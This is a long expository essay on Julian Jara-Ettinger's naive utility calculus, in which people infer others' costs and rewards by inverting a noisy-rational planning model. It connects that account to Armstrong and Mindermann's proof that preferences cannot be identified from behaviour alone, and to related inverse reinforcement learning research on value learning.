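# Julian Jara-Ettinger's account of how people infer goals and costs, and what it offers AI value learning

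## How people infer what others want from what it costs them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to other people and to use them to predict and explain their behavior. It includes inferring what people want from their choices, but a choice alone is a poor guide to that. A woman who takes an apple when the oranges are on the top shelf may love apples, or she may just not feel like climbing. If she climbs up for an orange, few people would doubt that she wanted it. To interpret either choice, an observer has to know or guess the cost of the alternative.

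Since his doctorate at MIT, Julian Jara-Ettinger, a cognitive scientist with posts in psychology and computer science at Yale University, has studied how people infer what others want from what it costs them. With Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum, he proposed the naive utility calculus, the theory that people, from early childhood, interpret others as maximising utility, which is reward minus cost. Reward is what an agent (anyone who acts) gains from an outcome, and cost is the effort, time or risk it takes to reach that outcome. The theory is called naive because people use it without ever having studied it. AI researchers who work on value learning are interested in the same inference because they want a system to work out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, without anyone having to specify it by hand.

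### Reading minds by running a model backwards

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI. The relevant kind of reinforcement learning model combines a description of the world with a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world. It then computes a policy (a rule for what the agent does in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible at the least cost. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backward from an agent's observed actions to infer the reward function, and sometimes the beliefs, that would explain them.

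In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019), Jara-Ettinger describes theory of mind as having these same two directions. On this account, you predict what a friend will do by running a reinforcement learning model forwards with the beliefs and desires you suppose she has, and you infer those beliefs and desires from her actions by inverting the model.

Jara-Ettinger gives the example of a friend who fails to turn up for coffee. Perhaps something distracted her on the way, or she lost track of time, or she got the date wrong. Then you remember that the café has a second branch next to her office, and it seems likely that she is waiting there. Each of these explanations would leave you sitting alone, so you can't tell from her absence which is right. Jara-Ettinger concludes that an observer has to keep several explanations in play and weight them by how well they account for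 what happened. Bayesian inference is the standard way to do that. It also requires a prior, which is how likely the observer thinks each explanation is before seeing the behaviour. You would have different priors for a scatterbrained friend and a punctual one, so you would draw different conclusions from the same absence.

Jara-Ettinger describes people's mental model of other minds as "roughly equivalent" to a reinforcement learning model, a looser claim than the paper's title might suggest. He concedes that researchers disagree about which parts of the two models correspond. Some have read the reward function as a person's goals, others as desires, and others as intentions tied to a particular context. These accounts share a forward model of how minds produce actions and a procedure for inverting it. Jara-Ettinger's Python package *Bishop* combines both in one object, which can simulate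 how a hundred random agents would cross a map and infer the costs and rewards behind a path someone took.

### The formulas

The naive utility calculus fills in the forward model. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, give it first in a simple form, in which costs attach to actions, rewards attach to states of the world, and the agent knows all of them. (Behaviour can be carved up in other ways, since some people enjoy the climb.) Take a plan π that leads through a series of actions a₁, a₂, … aₙ to some end state. When only the end state carries a reward, the utility of the plan is

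U(π) = R(end state) − [C(a₁) + C(a₂) + … + C(aₙ)]

where R is the reward function and C the cost function. An ideal agent picks the plan with the highest utility, and stays put if every plan comes out negative.

Real agents misjudge things, and observers know it. So the theory replaces "picks the best plan" with a probability:

p(π) ∝ exp(U(π)/κ)

This is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which an agent is more likely to choose better plans but makes random mistakes. The number κ, always above zero, sets the amount of noise. With two plans and κ = 1, an agent takes the better one about 73% of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and about 98% of the time if it is better by 4. As κ shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a perfect maximiser, and as κ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. The formula also fits how people interpret hesitation. Someone who hesitates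 between two dishes probably likes them about equally, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that observers can use hesitation to infer this kind of preference.

Inference then runs the other way, by Bayes' rule:

p(C, R | actions) ∝ p(actions | C, R) × p(C, R)

The left side is how plausible a pair of cost and reward functions is once the observer has seen the actions. The last term is the prior. The middle term is how probable the actions would be if those costs and rewards were the true ones. The observer computes it with the forward model, multiplying the probability that the agent adopts each possible plan by the probability that the plan would produce these actions, then summing over all the plans. The observer infers costs and rewards jointly. A long detour could mean that the agent valued the prize highly or that the walking was easy, so the observer keeps both possibilities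 in play until further evidence distinguishes them.

### Why effort is informative

An observer can infer a good deal from the subtraction alone. Suppose the observer knows only that a prize is worth between 0 and 100 to a stranger, with every value equally likely, and that there is no noise. If the stranger accepts a cost of 5 to get the prize, it must be worth more than 5 to him. That rules out only 5% of the range, so the observer has learned very little. If the stranger accepts a cost of 90, the prize must be worth between 90 and 100 to him.

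Unlike accepting a prize, declining it reveals more about what a person wants when the cost is low. Someone who turns down a prize at a cost of 5 values it at less than 5, while someone who turns it down at a cost of 90 might like it to almost any degree. This is why refusing to pass the salt is much ruder than refusing to help someone move house.

Observers can use the same reasoning to infer costs when they know the rewards. A person who passes up something she badly wants probably faced a high cost. An observer learns very little about how hard something was to get if the person who passed it up barely wanted it.

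Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use this logic to reinterpret an older finding about toddlers. If someone pulls three toy frogs in a row out of a box that holds mostly ducks, 20-month-olds infer that the person prefers frogs. They don't infer this when the box holds mostly frogs. On their account, a person with no preference takes whatever comes to hand, which in the first box would be ducks, so a person who takes three frogs has gone to some trouble to get them. This explanation fits the finding, but it came after the experiment, so the theory still needed experiments of its own.

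### Crackers, cookies and climbing

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 96 children aged five and six, reported in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*. In one, five-year-olds watched a puppet, Ernie, choose between crackers and cookies. He took the crackers when the two treats were equally far away, but took the cookies when those were closer. The question was which treat Ernie liked more.

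Counting choices gives a tie, but under the calculus both choices fit a preference for crackers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the cookies in the second scene are 3 cost units nearer than the crackers. If Ernie chooses without noise, his first choice means that crackers are worth more to him than cookies. His second means that they are worth less than 3 units more, or he would have made the longer trip. So the crackers' advantage is between 0 and 3 units.

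Now suppose Ernie can make mistakes, with κ = 1, and the observer considers only two hypotheses, which are equally likely at the start: crackers are worth 1 unit more to Ernie than cookies, or 1 unit less.

| | Crackers worth 1 more | Crackers worth 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| Takes crackers at equal distance | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Takes cookies when they are 3 units nearer | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Both choices together | 0.64 | 0.26 |

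Dividing 0.64 by the sum of 0.64 and 0.26 gives about 0.71, so the observer is now 71% sure that Ernie prefers crackers. The first scene alone would have made the observer 73% sure. The second lowers that only slightly, because Ernie would be likely to take the nearer cookies whichever snack he preferred.

The answer also depends on assumptions that the observer does not get from Ernie's choices. An observer who thinks Ernie is more careful (κ = 0.5) ends up 88% sure that he prefers crackers, and one who thinks he is more erratic (κ = 2) ends up only 58% sure. An observer who started out believing, at odds of four to one, that puppets prefer cookies would still lean towards cookies after both scenes, giving crackers a probability of only 38%.

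The children said that Ernie liked crackers best, as the calculus predicts, so they were not just counting his choices. But a child could reach the same answer with a simpler rule, such as "only trust a choice when both things are equally close", which doesn't involve rewards or subtracting costs from them.

The climbing experiment is harder to explain away like that. Children met two puppets, one who liked crackers more than cookies and one who liked both the same. The experimenters put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. Then they asked the children which puppet couldn't climb. Neither puppet had tried, so their behaviour alone didn't distinguish them. The children picked the one who preferred crackers. The puppet who liked both had no reason to climb, whether or not he could, but the other had passed up the food he preferred, which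 a high cost of climbing explains. To answer correctly, a child has to treat the rewards as known and infer the cost. The samples were modest (96 children over four experiments, an average of 24 each), but the design is clever and the prediction is specific.

Four-year-olds can also infer what someone knows from how she reacts to what she chose. In the full theory, agents act on the costs and rewards they expect, which may differ from the ones they get, so a person new to something should regret her choices more often. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues report that children watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, after which one of them said "yuck". Asked which puppet had never seen these fruits before, the children correctly picked the one who had said "yuck". When they were told which puppet was the novice, they could also guess which one had said it.

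The youngest children in this line of research were two-year-olds, who watched two puppets make a toy play music, one on the first attempt and the other only after several. At first, the children preferred to play with the competent puppet and also thought he was nicer. Then a parent asked for help with the toy, and both puppets refused. The children still wanted to play with the competent puppet, but now they judged the clumsy one to be nicer. If they had simply liked one puppet more, they would have chosen the same one for both. Instead, they seem to have reasoned that the competent puppet could have helped easily and so cannot have cared much, while the clumsy one had an excuse because helping would have been harder for him.

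It is unclear how much earlier the calculus begins. After infants have watched a figure hop over a barrier to reach another, they look longer if it keeps hopping once the barrier is gone, as though they expected it to take the efficient route. But infants could expect short paths without having a general notion of cost. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say that settling this would take experiments that set path length, time and energy against one another. They leave open whether infants already have a general measure of cost or develop one later from something more limited.

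### Numbers from adults

A child's answer to "which one?" can show only that an inference goes in the right direction. To test whether people weigh costs and rewards in roughly the proportions the formulas give, researchers have asked adults for graded judgements.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe a task in which adults see a map of an agent's path from a square on the left to a target on the right. Along the way, the agent may pick up an orange package, a white package or neither. The map has different types of terrain, some of which may be harder to cross than others. From the path alone, participants judge how costly each terrain is for this agent and how much each package is worth to it. In one case, the researchers' model infers that the blue terrain is easier to cross than the pink and that the white package is worth more than the orange. The researchers varied the path, objects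 and terrain across many maps and compared people's judgements with the model's.

An earlier conference paper, *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, reports that the model fits human judgements better than simpler models that only infer goals. The comparison is fair because goal inference was the established approach, but those models are fairly easy to outperform on these particular questions. A model that represents only where someone is heading can identify the white package as the target, but it cannot represent that the agent likes the package a lot and finds mud tiring. In his doctoral thesis, *The inner life of goals*, Jara-Ettinger (2016) makes the stronger claim that the model predicts "with quantitative accuracy" how people attribute costs and rewards.

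Later work has taken the framework into social territory. Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum applied it to judgements of competence in 2020, as Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, note before testing it on something subtler, consideration for others. In their task one person takes a fixed number of snacks from a shared supply of two kinds, and a second person gets whatever is left. The first person's utility is a weighted sum:

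U = w₁ × (own reward) + w₂ × (expected reward of the other person)

A chooser who gives a weight of 1 to themselves and 0 to the other person is purely selfish, and one with the reverse weights is purely altruistic. Participants saw the choice, what the chooser liked and what the chooser believed the other person liked, and inferred the weights. In another experiment, participants learned how much the chooser cared and inferred what the chooser knew. The model captured the pattern of participants' answers across four experiments. Versions that ignored the chooser's knowledge failed to explain judgements of how much the chooser cared. Knowledge matters to these judgements because leaving someone the last doughnuts is considerate only if you have some idea that they like doughnuts.

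The most instructive part of the paper is a failure in the first version of the model. That version simply added up rewards, so two cupcakes were worth twice as much as one. If the chooser has no idea what the other person likes, leaving two cupcakes then has the same expected value as leaving a cupcake and a doughnut, so the model rated the two choices equally considerate. But people think it kinder to leave one of each. Davis and colleagues fixed the model by making each further item of the same kind count for less. If a second cupcake is worth half as much as the first, two cupcakes are worth 1.5 units and the mixed pair is worth 2, which matches people's judgments.

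The repair is sensible, since almost everybody tires of cupcakes, and the researchers set its parameters, like the noise parameter, from a pilot study rather than fitting them to the main results. Still, the idea that people assume others maximise utility predicted the wrong answer until the researchers added the right assumption about what utility looks like, so the explanation depends on that added assumption.

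### A theory of how people think others act

The naive utility calculus describes the theory that ordinary people apply to one another. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues write that it is "not a scientific account of how people act", and people's actual behavior can differ from the theory. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is wrong in general about how the physical world works but good enough for catching a ball. Economists once used much the same mathematics to describe actual decisions, but it fails to predict what people do in many economic settings. They suggest the two accounts may be similar because early utility theorists were writing down common sense, as the psychologists are doing now.

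They argue that commonsense psychology is right at its core, at least for everyday choices about reaching, fetching and helping. People understand each other more often than not. Jara-Ettinger goes further and suggests that theory of mind may work well because it only approximates how people choose, leaving out detail that would not help predict what people do.

The approximation can lead to wrong inferences, and the 2016 paper gives an example. When somebody fails to help although helping would have been easy, observers tend to conclude that the person doesn't care. This follows from the calculus, since declining a low-cost action implies that its reward was low. But the person may have wanted to help and planned badly, or faced a cost that nobody else could see, and her behaviour would look the same in each case.

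## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of watching is enough to settle such cases. Somebody who fails to help once may have planned badly, while somebody who never helps, however easy it would be, looks selfish, but even then behaviour alone can't confirm the selfishness. Armstrong and Mindermann had machines that learn human values in mind, but their proof applies to any observer, including people.

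Researchers already knew that IRL has some milder ambiguities. If you double all of a person's rewards and costs, the best thing for her to do stays the same, so you can't tell from her behaviour which version is right. This is harmless, because she ranks her options in the same order either way. Seeing someone in too few situations is more of a problem. A man who cycles to work every day may love cycling, or there may be no bus. You can find out by watching him in a town that has buses, and if he always acts optimally, watching him in enough different environments will resolve every ambiguity of this kind.

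Armstrong and Mindermann show that a person's preferences remain ambiguous even to an observer with complete knowledge of how the world works and of her policy. This observer can already predict everything she will do, so would learn nothing more by watching her, but may still not know what she wants.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The observer has only a person's policy, π, from which to infer both her reward function, R, and the planner, p, that turns R into π. "Planner" is Armstrong and Mindermann's term, and it includes all her good sense and all her biases. Noisy rationality is one planner among many. R covers actions as well as outcomes here, so it includes the costs in the naive utility calculus. A planner-reward pair, (p, R), is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

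Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof takes one line, and they call it trivial. For any R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π. If a woman spends her weekends nursing her sick father, her behaviour is compatible with wanting him dead, provided her planner makes her nurse him whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

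A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. The usual measure is regret, the difference between what the best policy would earn under the person's true rewards and what the machine's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy m that the machine might follow,

max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × (max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R))

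so there is always some reward function for which the machine does at least half as badly as it possibly could. An example shows why. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, and that no other reward function has a wider gap. The machine's policy earns 4. If R is the true reward function, the machine falls 6 short. But R with its signs reversed fits the person's behaviour too, and under that the machine earns −4 when it could have had 10, which is 14 short. The two shortfalls always add up to 20, so the machine can't get both of them below 10.

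### Three absurd pairs and a reversed puppet

Some compatible pairs reproduce a person's behaviour exactly but are absurd interpretations of that person. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate and give three examples.

| Pair | Planner | Rewards | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Ignores rewards and produces π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
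| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |

If a smoker has tried and failed to quit ten times, the greedy pair implies that she wanted to fail every time. Economists who use the idea of revealed preference infer what people want from their choices by assuming that they choose rationally, and the greedy pair takes that idea too far.

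You can add the minus signs in the last row to any pair of planner and reward function, including the true one. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R), because the signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss Ernie, the puppet who chose between crackers and cookies, but their reversal applies to him too. Suppose crackers are worth 5 to him, cookies are worth 4, and each step costs him 1. The reversed Ernie dislikes both snacks, crackers more than cookies, and enjoys every step. He also always picks the option he likes least, so he behaves exactly as the original does.

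| | Crackers | Cookies | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie, both snacks 1 step away | 4 | 3 | Crackers, the best |
| Ernie, cookies 1 step away, crackers 4 | 1 | 3 | Cookies, the best |
| Reversed Ernie, both snacks 1 step away | −4 | −3 | Crackers, the worst |
| Reversed Ernie, cookies 1 step away, crackers 4 | −1 | −3 | Cookies, the worst |

The same problem arises when choices are noisy. If Ernie takes the better snack 73% of the time, reversed Ernie takes that same snack 73% of the time, so under Bayes' rule the observer's relative confidence in the two doesn't change.

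### Why simplicity does not help

Computer scientists call results like the first theorem "no free lunch" theorems. They show that an observer can't draw conclusions without making assumptions. Usually, it is enough to assume that simple explanations are more likely. Infinitely many rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people would bet that 10 comes next. The important part of the paper is the proof that this assumption is not enough to infer preferences from behaviour. One reviewer of an earlier draft, in NeurIPS's published reviews (2018), thought that the no free lunch part added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and that the paper should emphasise simplicity instead.

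Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing, K, as the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Given a program for any compatible pair, you can get the person's policy by applying the planner to the rewards, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given a program for the policy, you also need very little code to build a degenerate pair. For the indifferent one, you add an instruction to ignore the rewards and then set them all to zero. If c is the most that these additions can cost, then for every compatible pair (p, R)

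K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. Say that the shortest program for everything a person would do runs to a billion characters. A degenerate pair needs perhaps a few hundred more, and the true account of her desires and failings can't need much less than a billion. As for the reversed pair, you get it from the true one by adding two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

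Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that steps such as flipping a sign or applying a planner are short to write, which is true of ordinary programming languages. The assumption rules out a language designed so that the character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes an enormous amount of code to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

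They conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that a sensible pair has to quantify a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as rational, and change their minds about it, so any particular judgement about this contains information that isn't in the behaviour. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

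This conjecture matters because the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest pair. The standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of program, so if the sensible pair were only 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would be about a million times more likely. The same reviewer complained that the draft put no limit on the size of its constant and didn't justify the assumption that the sensible pair is complex, but found the later explanation of that assumption convincing. I agree, because a catalogue of someone's biases is surely longer than an instruction to ignore her rewards. The sign reversal doesn't need the conjecture, since it changes the program by only a minus sign or two, which is too small a difference to determine whether a mother loves her children.

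### People do it every day

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people as well. Yet people constantly work out what others want, and the others often confirm that they got it right. To agree about what someone wants, people must therefore share assumptions about what she values, or how rational she is, that they couldn't have learned by observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

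In 2019 Armstrong suggested where people get the assumptions they use to infer preferences from behaviour. He supposes that everybody has an "empathy module", which estimates a person's preferences from her behaviour, and a prediction module, which uses that estimate to predict what she will do next. On his account, evolution tends not to produce more variation than it needs to, so the modules differ little from person to person. If Hannah and John both watch Kate, they reach similar conclusions because they have similar modules, and Kate agrees with them because she uses the same module on herself. Their predictions are accurate because the two modules evolved together. In *Humans interpreting humans*, a post from the same year, Armstrong states the assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what they really are. This is why almost everyone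 accepts that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you.

Armstrong expects the modules to fail in unusual situations, such as those involving AIs or people who have altered their own minds. The modules also vary between cultures. Americans tend to explain what someone does by her character, while Indians give more weight to her circumstances. Armstrong also thinks programmers build their own modules' judgments into software without noticing. To train a clickbait detector, for example, they collect articles that people click on but don't really want to read. The click data doesn't show which articles those are, so the programmers judge that themselves.

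One reader answered that values are like the files on a computer. You could simulate the computer atom by atom without mentioning files, so an argument like Armstrong's would prove that computers have no files. On this view, a person's values are by definition whatever best explains her behaviour at a useful level of detail, so that what she does serves them better than most things she could have done. This definition rules out reversed Ernie, who always does the worst thing he can, but it does so by stipulating that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is an assumption about the planner. Armstrong says that in such disputes both sides accept the same assumption and draw the same conclusion, and differ only over whether to call the assumption a choice or an obvious truth.

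Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further and argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which you treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it. Armstrong's preference stance is for finding out what someone wants in order to satisfy it, and an interpretation that predicts a person well may be useless for that. He writes that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and "would not be wrong" to conclude that they are fully rational.

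The theorem covers only what people do, so it leaves open that facts about how they think could reveal their preferences. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that you could tell which by reading the algorithm that Alice follows, as long as you knew what its symbols meant, which is hard to find out for a brain.

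### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Inferring rewards from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about the planner. If the assumption is exactly right, it helps a great deal. Suppose the observer knows that a person is noisily rational, how the world responds to her actions, and her discount factor, which sets how much less she cares about a reward for each step of delay. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that only one kind of ambiguity then remains. Roughly, her rewards could include a bonus for entering a place and an equal penalty for leaving it, and she would behave the same way as without them.

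Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless if you use the inferred rewards in the environment where you inferred them. If you use them in an environment that works even slightly differently, the rewards can be as wrong as possible.

No simple model of a person will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate also ask which errors matter. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about the amount of noise, κ, and still rank every policy correctly given unlimited data. (κ matters a good deal when there are only two choices to go on, as with Ernie.) No other part of the model can be wrong without putting that ranking at risk. Even a tiny mistake about the discount factor, or about how the world responds to actions, can lead to a very wrong reward function. These are worst-case results,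 so they show that large errors can happen, not that they usually will. But the observer may get no warning, because the wrong model still yields a definite reward function, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out.

Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for something like 1/(1 + t) of its value. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of such a person outside a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, which come one step after exercising, have a reward of 30. She buys a membership because the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer who assumed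 that she planned consistently would have to conclude that she values buying a membership for its own sake. Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows exactly how she discounts can't, in general, learn enough about her rewards from her behaviour to work out what a consistent planner with those rewards would do.

People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, compare two assumptions an observer might make about such a person. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero over time, it can be sure of learning only which option is best for her. If it assumes that she is becoming noisily rational, it can also use how often she still picks each of the other options to infer how much worse that option is. It can then learn how much she values each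 one, apart from a constant set by convention.

Better assumptions about the planner do improve predictions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a reason why they have to assume a planner. They assume that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. Their model predicted the next action of 52 people crossing a simulated road 65% of the time, against 55% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, the figures were 72% and 63%. These results are good evidence that people's foresight is limited, but no evidence about the sign of their rewards, because a pedestrian who wanted to be run over, and always did whatever was worst for that aim, would have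 crossed the road in exactly the same way.

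## The assumptions that let people settle on one explanation

When a man crosses a busy road safely, his actions are consistent with wanting to be run over and failing at it. Hardly anyone who watches him concludes this, because observers make assumptions that count against it. Jara-Ettinger's papers contain at least four: that others choose better plans more often than worse ones, that actions have costs and outcomes bring the reward, that most people want similar things, and that most people believe similar things.

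Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set out the first three assumptions a year before Armstrong and Mindermann published their proof, and the fourth comes from Jara-Ettinger's 2019 review. Matching these assumptions to the proof's degenerate pairs connects two bodies of work, and Jara-Ettinger does not claim that his assumptions answer the proof.

### Better plans are likelier than worse ones

In the formula for noisy rationality, κ, which sets the amount of noise, must be above zero. This rules out two of the three degenerate pairs. In one, the planner ignores rewards. A noisily rational agent who wanted nothing and minded nothing would pick among plans at random, so someone who cooks dinner every evening must want something. In the other, the planner seeks out the worst option, which would require a negative κ. With κ = −1, for example, an agent choosing between two plans that differ by 1 unit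 takes the better one only 27% of the time. The assumption also excludes Reversed Ernie, who hates both snacks and always takes the one he hates more, because he too needs a negative κ.

Babies seem to make this assumption. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite a finding that ten-month-olds look surprised when someone shows a negative emotion after reaching a goal, but not after failing to reach it. They apparently expect people to be pleased when they get what they were after. (You could object that a smile is behaviour too, and that reversed Ernie smiles because it is the last thing he wants to do. Babies evidently don't consider this.)

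The assumption misleads observers about people who consistently make bad choices. If a man loses money at the casino every Friday, an observer who relies on the assumption would infer that he values the evenings more than the money, even though he may regret each one by Saturday.

### Actions cost and outcomes reward

A positive κ does not help with the third degenerate pair, which rewards a person for doing exactly what she does. A perfect planner with those rewards would behave as she does, so this pair does not imply that she is irrational.

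Jara-Ettinger and colleagues admit that behaviours have "multistable cost-reward decompositions", which means that an observer can split the same behaviour into costs and rewards in several ways. A hiker on a summit may have put up with the climb for the view, enjoyed the climb and put up with the wind at the top, or enjoyed all of it. The researchers propose that people choose between such explanations using a prior that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding. People credit an action with a reward of its own only when this default can't explain what happened.

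The calculus gives crackers a single value in both scenes, which is a further assumption about Ernie. Because of it, you can't bring back the degenerate pair by rewarding whatever outcome the person reaches. Ernie took the crackers once and the cookies once, so to say that he wanted what he got each time, you would have to let the value of crackers change between the scenes.

The 2016 paper states the default as an assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. In one study it cites, infants watched an adult switch on a light-up toy with her head. They copied the odd movement more often if her hands had been free than if they had been full. Wanting to light up the toy was enough to explain why she used her head when her hands were full. But when her hands were free, she had passed up an easier method, so the infants seem to have inferred that she had some other reason.

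The default misleads observers about people who enjoy the activity itself. A woman who walks four miles to a café because she likes walking will look as if she loves its coffee.

### Most people want much the same things

Costs and rewards differ from person to person, but within limits. Nearly everybody prefers two cookies to one, and a long walk is more tiring than a short one. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that observers start from what people have in common and use a person's behaviour to work out how she differs. By 18 months, children understand that one person may like something more than another does. It is an open question whether children learn what people have in common by comparing them, or start by assuming that everyone is alike and learn the differences later.

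Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that every reward function fits a person's behaviour. A prior about what people usually want makes most of those functions very unlikely. This prior is also a second reason to doubt reversed Ernie, since few people hate all food.

In his 2019 review, Jara-Ettinger explains why observers need such a prior even to interpret someone buying a coffee. She may want the drink or the company of friends, and she may have skipped a better café because it is far away or because she has a meeting soon. He writes that "actions alone do not contain enough information" to show how many costs and rewards are involved. He concludes that IRL needs "strong inductive biases", meaning built-in leanings towards some explanations over others. These would draw on what people generally want, what usually matters in a given setting and what this particular person is like.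 Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion, but his point is narrower because he asks how to tell a person's motives apart, while they ask how anyone could know that she acts on them sensibly.

Observers can also share a prior that is wrong. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people choose between two ways of dividing payoffs between themselves and someone else, and predict how others would choose. The predictors rightly expected choosers to care mostly about themselves, as choosers gave their own payoff roughly nine times the weight of a stranger's. But they also expected choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the choices showed that choosers minded being ahead more.

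That result may not hold up, because it conflicts with earlier research and depends on a formula that Stanley and colleagues selected from 526 candidates. Still, it illustrates why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since observers who share a mistaken prior can all reach the same wrong conclusion about a stranger.

### Most people believe much the same things

An observer who can attribute any belief to a person can make almost any behaviour look rational. For example, a woman who feeds soup to her sick father might want him dead and believe the soup is poisoned, in which case feeding him would be a rational plan.

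Jara-Ettinger suggests that people avoid this problem by assuming that others' beliefs are mostly like their own and looking for the few differences that matter. He offers this as a description of what people appear to do, not as an experimental result. If Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, you infer that she didn't know about the wine, without considering whether she knows that she is standing up or what she thinks the speed of sound is. The IRL models he reviews could not simplify the problem this way, because each hypothesis about someone's beliefs had to describe everything that person believed. He proposes that a model should start from its own picture of the world and represent only the important differences in the other person's beliefs.

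The assumption misleads an observer who overlooks an important difference. If you arrange to meet a friend at a café with two branches and she doesn't turn up, you may wait a long time before you realize she meant the other one.

In the case of the woman nursing her father, the four assumptions count against the three degenerate pairs, the reversed pair, and the story about the soup.

| Reading of her behaviour | Assumption that counts against it |
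|---|---|
| She wants nothing, and would nurse him whatever she wanted | Better plans are likelier |
| She hates everything she does, and always does what she hates most | Better plans are likelier |
| She wants only to go through these exact motions | Actions cost and outcomes reward |
| She wants him dead, and always does what serves that aim worst | Better plans are likelier; most people want the same things |
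| She wants him dead, and believes the soup is poisoned | Most people believe the same things; most people want the same things |

### Allowing for ignorance

People often choose badly because they don't know something, and even young children allow for that. Four-year-olds who heard a puppet say "yuck" after choosing a rambutan inferred that she had never seen the fruit before. When the puppet changed her mind instead, children again identified her as the one who was new to the fruit. They drew similar conclusions about puppets who misjudged costs. By attributing her choice to a wrong expectation, the children could still assume that the puppet chose sensibly, without supposing that she wanted something nasty.

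Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model that jointly infers what someone wants, believes and has seen. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot, but he walks past it and around a building until he can see the other spot. He finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, observers judge that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.

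The model assumes that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, and then plans a route on which each step has a small cost. Like the naive utility calculus, it allows for random mistakes. The researchers measured how closely its answers correlated with people's average ratings in 73 scenarios, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. They also tested versions with parts removed, and simple rules based only on which way the student moved.

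| Model | Match with judgements of desires | Match with judgements of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
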